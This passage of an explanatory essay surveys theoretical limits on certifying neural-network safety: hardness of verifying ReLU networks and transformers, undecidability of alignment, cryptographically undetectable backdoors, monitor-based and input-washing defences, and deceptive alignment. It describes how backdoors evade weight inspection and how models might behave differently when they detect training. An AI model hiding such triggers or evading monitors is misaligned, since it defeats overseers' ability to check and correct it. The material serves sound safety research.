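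Someone who relies on a certificate also needs evidence that it applies to the system they are using. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, and it is especially hard with a chatbot because users cannot see which weights produce its answers. Her essay also recommends approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. That would force developers to recheck their updates, but the company behind the archive tool could still change the tool the day after an approval.

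## What do hardness and impossibility results rule out?

Quick checks would make it easier to recheck a system after every change, but computer science theorems show that no method can be quick for every network unless a widely held conjecture is false. They also show that no method, quick or slow, can determine the behaviour of every program. Cryptographers have shown that an inspector with all of a model's weights can still miss some backdoors. Each result rests on assumptions, and some of those assumptions do not hold for the systems people want to certify.

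### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Katz and colleagues, who verified the aircraft networks, also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, known as 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. A small example has variables a, b and c and two clauses:

- a, or b, or c
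- not a, or not b, or c.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. A single ReLU can then check a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

clause score = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Each clause scores 0 if all three of its conditions are false and 1 otherwise, and the network adds up the scores. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the first clause scores 1 and the second 0, so the output is 1. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both clauses score 1, so the output is 2, which means the puzzle is solved.

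A network's inputs can usually be any number between 0 and 1, so the proof also has to exclude values such as 0.5. The specification can do this by covering only inputs for which x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero. Between 0 and 1, that happens only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues use a different expression, which as printed lets 0.5 through, but this one repairs the proof.)

For a puzzle with n clauses, the network's output reaches n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any network's output stays below a limit could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all of these puzzles, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

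The proof also shows that proving no input fails can amount to proving that a puzzle has no solution. Complexity theorists generally expect that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof of unsolvability, but this remains unproven. If they are right, some safe networks have no short certificate of safety, and neither a better verifier nor full access to the weights could produce one.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether a particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks, which shrank the search at least tenfold. The best current tools settle every benchmark query about those networks.

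Transformers raise a further difficulty because they can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a text and give one verdict, as a guardrail classifier does. It examines how hard it is to determine whether any text gets a given verdict. If the length of the text is limited, a program can always find the answer, but the problem is NP-hard for the idealised encoders in the paper. If the length is unlimited and the encoders compute with numbers of unlimited precision, no program can find the answer for every encoder.

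Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question answerable again for texts of any length. But the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the model's size. Unlike the conclusion about logic puzzles, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their results rule out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible.

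### Programs that can run for ever

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that every question about what programs do is undecidable, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

No verifier can always finish and correctly judge, for every program, whether that program would ever delete a certain file. If such a verifier existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, deletes the file if the verdict is "safe", and stops without deleting it if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict would be wrong. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this argument to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably.

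*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program that doesn't refer to its own verifier. An AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must not approve any program that would open a safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody had proved it when the paper was written. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, and certifying that it will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

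The table shows what finite evidence can establish about three kinds of rule, if programs may run without limit.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret memo the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe at step 500, anyone can confirm it by running the program for 500 steps. A finite record can't always confirm a violation of the other two rules, because a late answer might still arrive and a report that has stopped growing might start again.

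A time limit makes every rule decidable, but checking can still take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for nearly as long as the limit on some programs. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single network with a fixed-length input, because the network always stops and has finitely many possible inputs. With L bits of input, a program could check all 2ᴸ cases. This is impractical even for the aircraft networks, which have 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, cases if each of their five inputs is a 32-bit number.

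Melo and colleagues point out that putting such a network in a loop can make the theorem apply again. An agent feeds a model's outputs back to it, along with new information, and may continue indefinitely. If its memory is also unlimited, it can carry out any computation. They recommend a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Every real computer has limited memory, but even one megabit allows 2^1,000,000 states, so the limit has to be far smaller to help a verifier.

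In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that limits of this kind are not enough. He accepts that a program could in principle check one fixed, finite system. But an advanced AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether its next version will still be safe. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

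That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The heater in the previous section has a certificate that remains valid after any change to its neural network, because a simple program overrides the network when the house gets cold. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't require a general algorithm for predicting the network's next version. Gumbau Mezquita treats such safeguards as sacrifices of generality, which fairly describes their drawback, since the network no longer controls the heater in every situation.

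He also notes that Rice's theorem covers only behaviour. A program can easily check facts about how code is written, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Gumbau Mezquita sets these facts aside because safety concerns what a system does, but some of them guarantee how it will behave. A program with no command for deleting files, and no way to run other code, cannot delete a file. A gatekeeper that approved only such programs would reject many harmless ones but never approve one that deletes files. Pérez-Acle likewise suggests that a gatekeeper should not try to classify every program, since it needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, where such a list exists.

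### Backdoors that inspectors cannot see

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 result showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient program can detect, even with access to the full weights.

This limits what any inspector can achieve by examining finished models. Suppose an efficient inspection program rejects 99% of the models with such a backdoor. If it rejected only 10% of honest models from the same kind of training, its verdicts would help distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out. So it must also reject almost exactly 99% of the honest models. Likewise, a program that approves most honest models must approve most backdoored ones.

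Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for some networks, in which even unlimited computing power does not help much. The result makes three assumptions:

- The first layer has random weights that training never changes, and it produces far fewer numbers than it takes in.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
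- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is d, any test's rejection rates for the two groups can differ by at most d. With d = 0.02, for example, a test that rejects 99% of the backdoored models must also reject at least 97% of the honest ones.

The honest models that the inspector rejects have the same flaw as the backdoored ones, so the inspector is not rejecting safe models. The flaw is a pair of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. An attacker might use such a pair to pass off a harmful file as a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues note that every model meeting their conditions has these pairs, including models that nobody has tampered with. Planting the backdoor only lets the trainer find them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can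 find one in a reasonable time.

An inspector who rejected all these networks because they contained such pairs would therefore be right. The theorem shows that a network can have failures no efficient search will find, and that an inspector can't tell from the weights whether somebody already knows one. It does not provide a safe network that nobody can certify. In small experiments, the planted secret gave about a billionfold advantage over the best pairs that several known algorithms found, but the proof that the backdoor is undetectable does not apply at those settings.

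The second assumption also shows that a valid certificate can miss a failure that its specification doesn't cover. Developers sometimes limit how much each layer can stretch distances to certify that a small change to the input cannot greatly change the output. Such a certificate would be valid here, but it would not rule out the opposite failure, in which a large change to the input barely changes the output.

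*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean function and a backdoored one that differ on a single input. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can tell which of the two it has, even with the function's full description and the suspect input. No efficient inspector could therefore reliably approve the clean function and reject the other. But both functions are deliberately scrambled programs, and the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise.

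### Defending a model without inspecting it first

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if a monitor can catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function, f.
2. Chance selects a trigger input.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
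4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random because otherwise the attacker could pick any two functions that differ on rare inputs, and nothing would show which was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and repeats this many times with fresh inputs. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender raises an alarm.

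Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, the defender uses about 200,000 inputs for each new function, so each set has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered answer. With enough repeats, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against, though harder to find by testing. But for a network with a billion weights, d is probably a billion or more, so ε would have to be far below one in a billion. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

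Access to the internals can make the defence much faster. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input to reach an answer. A random input has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching an answer 40 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep answer, so the defender can run the tree once and raise an alarm if the input reaches an answer that is too deep. Similarly, a monitor for the three-unit network could flag every input that turns on the third unit, which would catch all the failures and flag only one random input in 2,000.

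Some rare failures lack such a visible sign. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. At each step in the formula, every possible combination of values still occurs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor looking for rare combinations at any one step would miss the failure. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the failure, but nobody has a general way to do this for large networks.

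Goldwasser and colleagues take another approach, removing a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Suppose a model takes a whole number x from 0 to 99 and correctly returns the last two digits of 3x, except at x = 7, where a backdoor makes it return 99. To find the right answer for 7, a program picks a random number u, runs the model on u and u + 7, and subtracts the first answer from the second, wrapping around at 100 throughout. If u is 52, the answers are 56 and 77, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7.

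This fails only if u is 0 or 7, which happens 2% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five independent attempts cuts the error rate to below one in 10,000. The program therefore has a probabilistic guarantee for every input, including the trigger, even though nobody has inspected the weights or established whether there is a backdoor. Randomised smoothing does not provide this protection, because it relies on inputs close to the user's, and an attacker could have corrupted all of them.

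The guarantee depends on the right answers having a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They consider this preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real systems. Good chatbot replies have no known structure of this kind.

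### Are planted backdoors a fair model of natural flaws?

The cryptographic results assume that an adversary controls how a model is made, but a developer may worry more about a flaw that no one intended. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think such flaws would be less well hidden. It considers attackers who can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't feasibly install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

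Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples when the secret rule was easy to learn, but stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Ordinary training also shapes a model through its data, so it seems unlikely to create a cryptographic trigger by accident. But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone looking for an unknown failure has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection.

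The theorem also leaves out failures in regions with no training data, because it assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the attack. If all the training examples for the three-unit network are below 0.999, they never turn on the third unit, so training on them neither creates nor corrects its weight of 1000.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They say the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's trigger would depend on how the model works out whether it is in training, rather than being chosen at random. Their learning-based defence might then fail, since the same kind of learning produced the deceptive model. They also think a trained network could be obfuscated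 in an informal sense, without cryptography, because researchers still find ordinary networks hard to reverse-engineer.

The cryptographic constructions probably make natural flaws look harder to find than they are. Experiments with simple planted backdoors may have the opposite effect, as Anthropic warned after its simple probe worked so well.

### Checking the training or changing the network

An inspector who cannot learn enough from the finished weights could also examine how the trainer produced them. In Bogdanov and colleagues' result, honest and dishonest training differ only in how the trainer generates the random numbers for the first layer. If the trainer had to take those numbers from a trusted public source, anyone could check that the layer matched, and the trainer could not plant the secret. The pairs of confusable inputs would still exist, but the trainer would have no advantage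 in finding them.

Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a defender who had the secret key used to build their construction could easily detect the trigger. Developers worried about deceptive alignment have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to reveal a trigger hidden in the final weights. ARC's plan to follow a network's structure throughout training relies on the same kind of access.

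A proof that a developer followed a stated training procedure would rule out tampering, but it would not show that the procedure produces safe models. Showing that would require a proof of how training shapes behaviour on inputs outside the training data, and no such proof exists for a large language model.

Developers can also design a network so that the property they need is easy to prove. Katz and colleagues' theorem applies to a verifier that has to handle every ReLU network, and a developer has to certify only one. The three-unit network needs just one more ReLU:

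z = 1.2 − ReLU(1.2 − y).

The new output z equals y when y is at most 1.2 and equals 1.2 otherwise, so it never exceeds the limit, however large the network that produces y. Melo and colleagues describe a general version, in which a judge program checks each output and substitutes an approved default if it finds a problem. They argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary systems afterwards.

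The added ReLU guarantees that the network meets the specification, but not that its answers are right. At x = 1, the network now returns 1.2 when it should return 1. For a language model, the judge program would again need a precise definition of harm.

Training a network to be easier to verify is less restrictive, because the network can still learn most of its behaviour from data. So far, image classifiers trained this way have lost considerable accuracy, but none of the theorems sets a minimum for that loss. A capable language model that is also easy to verify may be possible, but nobody has built one.
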